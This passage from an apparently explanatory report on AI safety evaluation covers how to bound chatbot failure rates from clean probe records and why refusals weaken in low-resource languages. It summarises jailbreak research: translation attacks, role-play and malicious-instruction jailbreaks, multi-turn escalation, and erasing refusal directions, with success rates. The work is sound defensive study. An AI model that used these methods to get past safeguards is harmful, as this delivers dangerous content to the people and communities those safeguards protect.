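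The stratum can be divided further, by language and then by subject, but each division leaves fewer probes per stratum and loosens the bounds until they are useless. The dividing therefore has to stop somewhere, and any bound depends on somebody's judgment that the inputs in a stratum are similar enough for one to stand for another. More clean probes of the same sort won't improve that judgment.

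Probes and messages can also differ in when they were sent. Probes from January tested the model as it was in January, and the company may have changed the model or its filters since.

*Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure* lists the mismatch between tests and use among the main issues in judging software that hasn't failed yet. Engineers can sometimes avoid it by building a simulator that produces the demands the system will face, as they do for nuclear protection systems. Public chatbot users have no such simulator and aren't trying to reproduce those demands.

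### Kinds that nobody has seen yet

In the cases so far, someone has listed the strata in advance. Often nobody can, because the trouble comes from a kind of input that no one has thought of. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) says that the "observed catalog looks like the world itself", so people assume that kinds they haven't seen don't exist.

The missing mass is the probability that the next input is of a kind not seen so far. You can estimate it from the inputs you already have by dividing the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once by the total number of inputs. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out this method while breaking German ciphers.

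Suppose somebody sorts 200 shared prompts by language and subject and finds 150 English role-play jailbreaks, 30 English medical questions, 12 Spanish jokes and 4 Hindi questions about the news. Each of the other four prompts is the only one in its category: a Welsh poem, a Hausa recipe, a Quechua greeting and a query about Maltese tenancy law. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 4/200, or 2%.

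The method works because only four of the 200 prompts are the sole examples of their kind. A prompt drawn at random from the pile therefore has a 2% chance of being a kind not found among the other 199. The 201st prompt should have about the same chance of being a kind not found among the first 200.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea from ecology to software testing. Ecologists use the insects they catch in a forest to estimate how many species remain uncaught. Security researchers similarly want to know how much of a program's behaviour is still unexplored after running a fuzzer, which tests software with automatically generated inputs. Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used library for reading image files and treated each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, giving a missing mass of about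 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the missing mass was below one in a million, and the library had not crashed.

Böhme argues that this estimate quantifies the risk that remains when testing finds no bugs. An undiscovered bug is one kind of undiscovered behaviour, so the chance that the next input exposes a bug can't exceed the chance that it triggers new behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also uses the estimate as an upper bound when a campaign has found no errors.

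Böhme adds in a footnote that the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. The same limit applies to the 200 prompts, which are a sample of what the crowd types. The 2% estimates the chance that the crowd's next prompt is of a new kind, which is the total q of the unseen strata. It doesn't show that the crowd has covered 98% of all possible inputs. The public's exposure is the total w of the unseen strata, which could be 2% or 30% and can't be calculated from the 200 prompts. Similarly, an ecologist who sets every trap on the forest floor can estimate how many ground beetles are still uncaught, but not how many species live in the canopy.

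Copied prompts lower the estimated missing mass even further. If users submit another 9,800 copies of one popular jailbreak, the four prompts seen only once go from 4 in 200 to 4 in 10,000, and the estimate falls from 2% to 0.04%. The lower estimate is correct, since the crowd's next prompt is very likely to be another copy, but nobody has tested anything new.

A single input can also be new in several ways at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program that, on its 100th run, enters a rarely visited branch of about a thousand steps. The number of steps seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to more than 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain something seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. The first prompt about land law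 in Hausa with text-message spelling should likewise count as one surprising prompt, even though it is new in three ways.

### Near misses

A failed attempt is crude evidence because it records only whether the prompt worked that time. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. If a prompt works 1% of the time, someone who tries it once will almost certainly see it fail and will probably conclude that it doesn't work.

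In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to forecast rare failures from a small test. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. A thousand queries that all gave clean answers still have small probabilities, some much larger than others. The researchers plotted the ten largest against how rare such large values were, on scales where extreme value theory predicts a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability in a much larger batch.

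Researchers tested the forecasts by having a language model write queries like those a person seeking dangerous information might send, then comparing predictions from a small batch with the results from a large one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the batch sizes they tried in that test, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to the whole batch. Low forecasts are the dangerous error because they can lead a developer to believe a model is safer than it is.

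Running each prompt many times would help with a neglected group of inputs. A developer who can run each of 100 Burmese prompts a few hundred times learns much more than one who runs each prompt once and sees them all fail. Public users can't easily provide this evidence, since few people send the same failed prompt 500 times.

The forecasts still apply only to larger numbers of the same kind of query. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. They studied only changes in the number of queries and left changes in the mix to later work. They also considered batches no more than about a thousand times larger than the test, while a week of ChatGPT queries is 18 million times larger than a test of 1,000.

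### Probers search

A good objection to almost everything above is that the formulas treat the crowd as drawing inputs at random, while real probers search. They notice which prompts nearly work, adjust them and share the results. An English speaker with a translation tool can send Burmese prompts without knowing any Burmese, and if they work, one post can bring thousands of people to a language that nobody had tried the day before. So a crowd weight of 0.01% may understate the crowd's reach, and by this argument somebody would already have found any easy way in through Burmese.

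That argument has force, and the calculation can include it. Suppose a hostile, well-crafted probe is 50 times as likely to get a harmful answer as an ordinary message in the same stratum. Then 100 probes that get no harmful answers provide as much evidence as 5,000 ordinary messages that get none. The bound drops from 3% to 0.06%, and the number of weekly failures consistent with the record drops from 5.4 million to 108,000. The multiplier of 50 is only an illustration, and I don't know of any measurement of it, but it must be well above one for the failures that probers look for.

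For other failures it may be below one. Someone trying to extract a forbidden answer isn't looking for a slightly wrong dose or a needless refusal, and would hardly notice either. Similarly, Jones and colleagues point out that automated search can miss a behaviour because it explores the wrong part of the system or stops at a solution that is only locally best.

Searching also makes it harder to tell when the search is finished. Böhme's fuzzer learned from its own results, building new inputs on earlier ones that had reached new code. With some programs the count of new paths seemed to level off and then shot up, for example once the fuzzer had hit on a particular value that the program checks for before going any further. Until then the statistics suggested that the search was nearly complete. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that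 estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk of such adaptive campaigns. An engineer who trusted them might stop when the campaign should run orders of magnitude longer. (Lee and Böhme's imaginary program errs the other way because its new steps arrive in bunches. Which error wins depends on the case.)

A prober who makes it possible for everyone to try Burmese inputs is much like the fuzzer that finds that value. This could happen, and it would make the crowd better at probing. Until it does, the record of failed attempts looks the same as it would if there were nothing to find.

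Users may avoid Burmese because the first people to try it failed. Those failures are already among the hundred attempts, so treating users' avoidance of Burmese as further support for the clean record would count them twice.

### Copied prompts are not independent trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but attempts are less independent when people share prompts. The WildChat logs contained thousands of uses of seven jailbreak prompts. If the chatbot's developer has blocked a prompt, the next thousand people to paste it will fail too, and their failures add little evidence to the first.

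Suppose the hundred probes in neglected languages were five prompts, each pasted by twenty people. If copies of a prompt always got the same result, there would in effect be only five trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 45% instead of 3%. Because chatbots answer partly at random, copies do add some information, so the right figure lies between the two. Repetition also weakens the pooled bound. If the million probes were 10,000 distinct prompts with a hundred copies of each, they could amount to as few as 10,000 trials, and the bound would allow 5.4 million failures a week, even before accounting for neglected languages.

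Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that an assessor doesn't have to assume tests are independent. They include doubt about independence in the calculation and derive conservative bounds for a system that has passed all its tests. Their method assumes operational testing, meaning tests that resemble real use, so it accounts for copied attempts but doesn't correct for a skewed mix of attempts.

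With both effects combined, five distinct prompts that each count as 50 ordinary messages make 250 trials. The bound is then 1.2%, so the record is consistent with up to about 2.2 million failures a week. That is less than half the original figure but still 40 times the pooled one. Different guesses would raise or lower it substantially.

Some conclusions don't depend on the guesses. A posted failure proves that a weakness exists, however the prober found it. A record with no failures is decent evidence against weaknesses that probers want to find and can reach with a translation tool, and it gets better as a wider range of people try a wider range of prompts. It is poor evidence about failures that nobody looks for, such as bad advice given in good faith. Where failure rates can differ between strata, the total number of probes is the wrong number to quote. A second million probes spread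 like the first would add a hundred in the neglected languages and halve the 5.4 million figure, whereas 900 independent, realistic messages in those languages would cut it by a factor of ten.

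## Why might safeguards that hold on common inputs fail on rare ones?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why safeguards that hold up against a million probes in English might still fail in Burmese. Most of the evidence compares languages, because researchers can translate one harmful request into twenty languages and count the refusals. The same causes could plausibly weaken safeguards on unusual subjects and spellings too.

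### Refusals learned from a narrower range of text

In pretraining, a chatbot's model learns to predict text from a huge collection, picking up languages, spelling habits, file formats and much else. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that the abilities learned in pretraining apply to more kinds of input than the refusals learned in safety training. A model may therefore be able to follow a kind of input that its safety training never covered, and answer it like any other request. They called this mismatched generalisation.

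Wei and colleagues' main example was text in a machine encoding, which turns a sentence into letters and digits that are meaningless to a human reader. GPT-4 answered some harmful requests in this form that it refused in plain English. The researchers thought that the model had learned the encoding during pretraining and that the safety data probably contained nothing so unnatural, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training data.

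Safety training may not cover unusual inputs that a model can still understand. "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested this idea by designing new attacks from it and from a companion idea, that a request can set a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests tried against GPT-4 and an early Claude. Predicting new failures is stronger evidence for an explanation than accounting for known ones, but the 96% figure covers attacks based on both ideas, and the models date from 2023.

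Languages seem to fit the same pattern. Safety training is rarely done outside English, and where it is, it covers a handful of high-resource languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by large AI developers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) An input that is unusual in two ways should be even further from the safety data. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested this prediction by combining attack techniques that a model could resist individually, and reports that the results supported it.

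Many models are not safest in English, as they would be if refusals reached only as far as the safety data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models from five developers. Twenty-two configurations, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek, gave harmful answers most often in English. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as how randomly it picks words, so the 22 come from far fewer models.

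Zhang and colleagues have no firm explanation for this reversal. The prompts were originally written in English, so they may work better in English, but the same pattern appeared with a second set that other researchers had built differently. Perhaps some companies tolerate more in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) also reports mixed results for open models tested in up to 60 languages, with Llama failing more often in English and Olmo failing more often after translation. Mismatched generalisation is therefore a risk that some models run and others largely avoid, and it doesn't explain what determines how far refusals extend.

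### Too little text to learn the language from

The trouble may start in pretraining, before safety tuning. *The Language Barrier* (Lingfeng Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined how much safety tuning helped in different languages. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the tuning often helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, links the failures to uneven pretraining. It also cites *The Language Barrier* as finding that models follow instructions of any kind less reliably in languages with fewer resources.

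If pretraining is the bottleneck, adding safety examples in Burmese will do little until the model has learned from more Burmese text. For example, a model that has barely learned the Burmese word for poison can hardly learn to refuse requests about poisons in Burmese.

Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. They separated how hard a prompt was in general from how much harder it became in a particular language. The prompts with the largest language-specific gaps tended to concern physical matters such as theft and weapons, while prompts about abstract matters such as discrimination had smaller gaps. Earlier work they cite found that models' internal representations match less well across languages for physical concepts than for abstract ones.

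Bad translation could produce the same gaps without any weakness in the model. In one case, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 945 translated prompts and found problems in about 11%. But across the whole set, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the gaps, so it mattered mainly for a few extreme cases. The native speakers also looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American social security numbers. This small sample suggests that an accurately translated question can still be strange in the new language.

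When a model answers a harmful request, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. More pretraining might fix the first problem, while a small adjustment might be enough to fix the second. Researchers can measure refusals from outside the model, but they have to examine its internals to tell which problem occurred.

### The refusal direction

Each layer of a model turns a message into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers run many harmful and many harmless requests through the model and average the points in each group. The arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one is called the refusal direction.

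*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that one direction in a model's internal activations affects whether it refuses. When the researchers removed the part of the activations along that direction, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to answer them. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether languages share a refusal direction, meaning a direction in a model's internal numbers associated with refusing requests. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages and ran them through open models. Removing the direction computed from English prompts made the models far more willing to answer harmful requests in every language. Removing directions computed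 from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked, typically raising the share of harmful requests answered to about 90% or more.

The languages seem to share one refusal mechanism, which helps anyone relying on English probes. But Wang and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests were often closer together in other languages than in English, so harmful requests triggered the shared mechanism less strongly. In Yoruba, the unmodified models answered more than half of the harmful requests.

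Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the work on one open model and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Belarusian behaved much like English. Adding the English arrow cut the share of harmful Belarusian requests that the model answered from 24% to 1%. It cut the share from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model still answered many harmful requests in those languages. Arrows computed from Bashkir and Tajik themselves did little. Erasing the Bashkir arrow even made the model refuse more in Bashkir, which suggests that the arrow was mostly noise. The model hardly ever refuses in Bashkir, so there are few refusals to compute an arrow from.

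Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, make the strongest case that models can internally represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it. They tested three open models in 23 languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers then used ten high-resource languages to find a direction in the models' internal representations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and scored every request by its position along that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused.

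Harmful and harmless requests both scored lower in low-resource languages than in English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses any request scoring above 10, and that in English harmful requests score about 14 and harmless ones about 4. If the Burmese scores are 8 and 2, the model still separates the two groups but refuses neither. When Aziz and colleagues added more of the arrow, refusals in low-resource languages recovered, though some harmful requests still got through.

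This suggested a simple fix. The researchers built a small classifier that reads the model's activations, then strengthens the refusal direction for requests that look harmful and removes it for the rest. They set it up for each language with only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. In the low-resource languages, the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

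Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and adapted them to local life. The researchers then measured how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless requests reappeared in each African language, along the direction that separates the two in English. The figure was under 10% for nearly every pairing of model and language, and in several it was negative, meaning that harmful requests leaned towards the harmless side. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%.

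Oppong and colleagues conclude that models encode the harmful ideas without passing them on to whatever produces refusals. Part of their evidence is that the literal and localised versions of a prompt landed very close together on the map. This shows that the model treats the two versions alike, but not that it recognises either as harmful. A Mistral reply that complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili is better evidence, because the model evidently understood the request, but it is only one reply.

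The two studies conflict over Amharic. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Amharic requests outscored harmless ones far more often than chance in all three of their models, including a Llama. Oppong and colleagues found that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones in their Llama. They used a different arrow (from English alone), different layers of the model and different prompts, any of which might explain the conflict. Both studies tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Aziz and colleagues also altered their models and watched what changed, which is better evidence about causes than measurements alone, which is all Oppong and colleagues took.

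I think the signal that a request is harmful usually survives in weakened form, but gets harder to detect as a language gets rarer. Zhang and colleagues' results from commercial models fit this. They sent each prompt ten times, and more prompts got a mixture of safe and unsafe answers in low-resource languages, as you would expect if the signal were close to the level that triggers a refusal. This also means that one safe answer is weaker evidence that a safeguard holds in Swahili than in English.

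### Text that breaks into many pieces

Before a model processes a message, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. Developers usually build the list from strings that occur often in a large sample of text. English dominates most such samples, so a common English word is usually a single token. A word in Amharic, which is written in a non-Latin script, may be split into many tokens, some smaller than a letter. The model has to learn what these long sequences mean from far less text than it has for English.

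The way a tokeniser splits text could weaken safeguards because the refusal signal depends on the model working out what a message is about. Oppong and colleagues found that all their models struggled with Amharic, with replies that repeated the question or came out in corrupted script, which suggested a problem with the tokeniser. They warn that the splitting probably distorted their measurements of Amharic too.

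Script can't be the main cause, however. Hausa uses Latin letters, and the English signal was as weak in Hausa as in Amharic. Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic, yet Ivanova's model refused most harmful requests in Belarusian and few in the other two. (Words in Latin or Cyrillic letters can also split into many tokens, so this evidence only rules out the simplest version of the explanation.)

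Under-trained tokens are the extreme case. A string can enter a tokeniser's vocabulary because it was common in the sample developers used to build the tokeniser, yet hardly appear in the pretraining text. The model then learns almost nothing about that token, and a message containing it can set off bizarre replies. These strings tend to be junk, such as usernames or scraps of code, so few people would type one by accident. They show how badly a model can behave on input it has barely seen, but they can't account for many of the failures in Hausa or Burmese.

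### Failures in the filters

The filters around a model are usually smaller programs, and if developers build them mainly from English examples, they can miss harmful requests in other languages that the model understands. A filter that handles five languages may be used with a model that handles fifty. Wei and colleagues argued for this reason that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a filter trained on Southeast Asian languages that stopped considerably more attacks in those languages than Llama Guard, a widely used general filter.

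The Frontier Model Forum notes that safety seems to weaken outside English and that it is unclear whether the model, the filters or both are responsible. It wants developers to test the model and the finished product separately. A test of the product alone can't show which part is failing. If the product gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests in Khmer, the model may be giving harmful answers to 50% of the requests while the filter catches 90% of those answers. The same result would occur if the model gave harmful answers to only 5% of the requests and the filter caught none of them.

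The first case calls for better safety training in Khmer, and the second calls for a filter that can handle Khmer. The risks also differ, because in the first case anyone who got around the filter would reach a model that complies half the time.

Most research on refusal directions uses open models without a filter, so it can't show how a commercial product would behave. Outsiders who test a commercial product often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. Only the developer can easily test both the model alone and the full product.

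### Incompetence that looks like safety

Weak ability in a language also limits the harm a model can do, because dangerous advice has to make sense to be dangerous. Native speakers working with Oppong and colleagues found that one model, when asked harmful questions in Twi, copied the prompt back or inserted Bible verses, which would be of little use to anyone trying to cause harm.

Whether nonsense replies look like safety depends on how researchers count them. Marx and Dunaiski count only harmful replies as jailbreaks, so nonsense lowers their jailbreak rate. Ivanova, like Wang and colleagues, reports the share of requests that a model did not refuse, which includes nonsense replies. Ivanova's 92% for Tajik may therefore include many useless replies. Even in Belarusian, where the model failed to refuse about 24% of requests, her separate measure of successful attacks was 16%.

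Some newer tests measure incoherence as well as harm. The grading instructions in *AfriGuard* (2026) give a low safety score to an answer that avoids harm only because it is garbled or off the subject. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of tests in African languages, counts off-target answers separately as "deflections". Igbo had many more deflections than Chichewa, although both belong to the test's lowest resource tier. Harmful answers and deflections showed no clear pattern when counted separately, but together they were more common in lower-resource languages.

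Deflections also rose in African languages when the prompts were harmless. A cautious model would answer harmless questions properly, so a model that produces nonsense for harmful and harmless prompts alike isn't exercising caution. Such a model would also give nonsense to someone asking in good faith about a child's fever.

Incompetence seems to explain much less about how strong commercial models behave in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues suspected that Grok looked safer outside English only because it hadn't understood the requests. They had another model sort its safe replies into genuine refusals and misunderstandings, and only 2.2% were misunderstandings. After they corrected for these, Grok's rate of harmful answers was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in the low-resource languages. However, the rarest languages in that study, such as Swahili and Javanese,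 have tens of millions of speakers, so the result might be different for Twi or Bashkir.

The protection that comes from a model's weakness in a language also fades as the model improves. If the next version writes better Twi, its harmful answers in Twi become more usable, but its refusals may not improve as quickly. Wei and colleagues warned that making models larger could widen the mismatch for this reason. An old model's safety record in a language it wrote poorly is therefore weak evidence that a more fluent successor will be safe.

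### Does safety training reach the languages it leaves out?

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, ran a direct test. They gave open models safety training in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages. These are the results for one model, Qwen-3-8B, with a standard method in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The figures are the shares of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer, as judged by GPT-4o:

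| Language | In the training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Bengali | Yes | 22.2% | 8.9% |
| Italian | No | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Vietnamese | No | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| Korean | No | 13.3% | 5.7% |
| Thai | No | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| Javanese | No | 19.7% | 35.9% |
| Swahili | No | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The training helped Italian, Vietnamese, Korean and Thai about as much as it helped the languages it included. It had no effect on Swahili and seems to have made Javanese worse. Six other training methods also left Swahili between 94% and 96%. So safety training transfers, but in this experiment it transferred to languages the model already handled fairly safely.

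On a second set of prompts, Javanese improved only slightly, and Bengali didn't improve with this method even though the training included Bengali. Javanese and Swahili started very far apart although both count as low-resource, so the label predicts little here. Javanese is related to Indonesian, which probably helps. The 95% figure for Swahili is high enough to raise some doubt about the judge's accuracy. Qin and colleagues had two other models grade the same answers, and the ranking of the training methods was consistent, but that doesn't show that the 95% is right.

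Their own proposal trains one copy of the model to match another. The first copy gets the harmful request in both English and Javanese, reasons in English and answers in Javanese. The second gets only the Javanese and learns to match the first, so nobody has to write expensive model answers in Javanese. They report that the method also improves safety in languages not used in the training. It presumably works best in languages where the model can already write a sensible reply.

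Safety training can also make a model less safe. In one study that Lemofouet and colleagues review, researchers trained multilingual models to copy a stronger model's refusals, and jailbreak rates rose by up to 16.6 points until they removed the ambiguous refusals from the data. In another, training a model on a new language weakened its safety even though all the training examples were harmless. A team that adapts an open model to its own language might weaken its safety without noticing.

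Neuwinger and colleagues rely less on transfer and include many more languages. They replaced the dangerous words in English prompts with placeholders, translated the remaining harmless text, and filled the placeholders with harmful or innocent terms, some specific to the local culture. This produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages. They report that training on the data made models more resistant to attack and less likely to refuse harmless requests in multilingual tests.

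Language models wrote and checked nearly all of those prompts, and they are least reliable in the languages where the data is most needed. People who rated a sample in 11 languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because the supposedly harmless version still sounded dangerous. A model that learns from such pairs may learn to answer some requests that a native speaker would want it to refuse.

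## Does asking in a low-resource language still get past a chatbot's refusals?

The leading commercial chatbots seem much harder to get past by translation alone than they used to be. In 2023, translation worked well against GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Success rates published since then range from 0% to 96%, sometimes varying widely for the same model, but much of that spread comes from how researchers ran and scored their tests.

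### The 2023 results

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, took 520 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench and ran them through Google Translate into twelve languages. They sent every version to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English, and labelled each reply as harmful, a refusal or unclear. An unclear reply was nonsense or missed the point, for instance by translating the request instead of answering it. These are some of their results:

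| Language | Harmful | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

GPT-4 gave harmful answers to five of the 520 requests in English and 276 in Zulu.

The study is better known for a larger number, 79%, which is the success rate of a combined attack using four low-resource languages (the last four in the table). Yong and colleagues imagined an attacker who tries each request in several languages, and counted a request as a success if at least one of the four produced a harmful answer. The average for a single low-resource language was 35%. If the four languages had succeeded or failed independently at their individual rates, at least one would have worked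 84% of the time, so 79% is roughly what you would expect from four tries.

For someone worried about a determined attacker, 79% is the right figure, but it shouldn't be compared with the 1% for English, which comes from a single attempt. The fairer comparison is the 11% that Yong and colleagues got by combining four high-resource languages (Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi). Combining four mid-resource languages gave 22%.

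A role-play jailbreak popular at the time succeeded in English 56% of the time, about as often as simply translating the request into Zulu. The jailbreak also produced more detailed harmful answers, which the researchers attributed to GPT-4 writing better in English.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues published similar findings the same month in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). They built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts with translations into nine other languages, and tested it on ChatGPT and GPT-4. When they sent the prompts unaltered, both models were about three times as likely to give harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

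Adding a malicious instruction to each prompt raised the rate of harmful answers in English from 0.6% to 72% for ChatGPT and from 1% to 28% for GPT-4. In other languages, the average rates with the instruction were 81% and 41%. The instruction therefore accounted for most of the increase, and using a language other than English added about 9 points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4.

When Deng and colleagues added the instruction, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79.05% of the prompts in at least one language. Yong and colleagues' combined figure was 79.04%, but the match is a coincidence, so neither result confirms the other. Deng and colleagues used different prompts and more languages, and Yong and colleagues added no such instruction.

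### The same requests on newer models

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, sent the same 520 AdvBench requests to six newer models in ten languages. One was GPT-4o, a successor to the model that Yong and colleagues tested, and four of the ten languages had also been in the 2023 study:

| Language | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o (2025) |
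|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 0.8% |

The number of harmful answers in Bengali fell from 69 to 4. Atil and colleagues had a model grade the answers, and the two teams may have translated the requests differently, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole drop. Atil's team didn't test Zulu, the language in which GPT-4 had done worst. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers in Swahili or Telugu, which they class as low-resource. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave eight in Swahili and none in Telugu.

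The open models in the same study still failed much as GPT-4 had in 2023. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 2% of the AdvBench requests in English, 35% in Swahili and 52% in Bengali. Qwen2.5 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from 0% in English to 45% in Swahili. A developer in Dhaka who builds a service on one of these models gets much weaker safeguards than a commercial chatbot has.

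Commercial models also gave few harmful answers in Marx and Dunaiski's single-question tests, which put 47 translated MultiJail prompts to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-3-mini. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu (about eight answers) and 13.0% in Kiswahili (about six). All seven models were at least a year old when the preprint came out in May 2026.

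Bad translation is unlikely to explain these low rates, because Marx and Dunaiski had dropped the poorly translated prompts. But 47 prompts are too few to rule out a modest weakness. By the rule of three, a model that gave no harmful answers to them could still have a true rate of harmful answers of about 6%.

Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. If language had no effect, differences at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% cut-off. Marx and Dunaiski concluded that language doesn't determine whether an answer is harmful. With so few prompts, a safer conclusion is that the effect was too small for their test to detect reliably.

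Marx and Dunaiski also contrast their results with the 83% harmful response rate that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. That figure probably comes from the runs with an added malicious instruction, in which ChatGPT averaged 81% outside English. Marx and Dunaiski added no such instruction, so the improvement is probably smaller than the contrast suggests. The Bengali results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are better evidence of progress because both teams used the same requests with nothing added.

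### Longer conversations

Marx and Dunaiski had much more success with conversations of several messages, in which the user approaches a harmful request gradually. They took 55 conversations from an existing English collection, translated the user's side automatically, and sent the messages one after another, whatever the chatbot replied. The table gives the lowest and highest harmful response rates among the seven models:

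| Language | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 83.6% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% | 78.2% |
| Kiswahili | 41.8% | 70.9% |
| isiXhosa | 21.8% | 58.2% |
| isiZulu | 21.8% | 58.2% |

English got past refusals as well as any other language, partly because the collection contains only conversations that had already got a harmful answer from some model in English. This favours English, since it leaves out any conversation that works only in isiZulu. Replaying the conversations shows that old successes often still work, but not how often new attempts would.

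Marx and Dunaiski then asked native speakers to correct the translated opening message and continue the conversation for up to ten messages, adapting to the chatbot's replies. The testers talked to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. Each language had three testers except Kiswahili, which had one.

| Language | Automatic | Native speakers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
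| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

(The preprint's introduction says that native speakers raised the isiZulu rate by 312.65%. That is a misprint for 12.65, and the figure is in percentage points.)

The reported overall rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%, but the five rates in the native-speaker column average 72.1%. The higher figure presumably counts every conversation equally, which gives extra weight to Afrikaans, the language with the most conversations and the highest rate. Weighting the languages equally in both averages gives a rise of about 12 points instead of 16.

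Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, because better-translated languages had higher success rates in the automatic tests, with correlations of about 0.9. But Google Translate and chatbots both tend to be weaker in languages with little text, so the correlation doesn't show whether lower success rates come from bad translations or from the chatbot not knowing the language.

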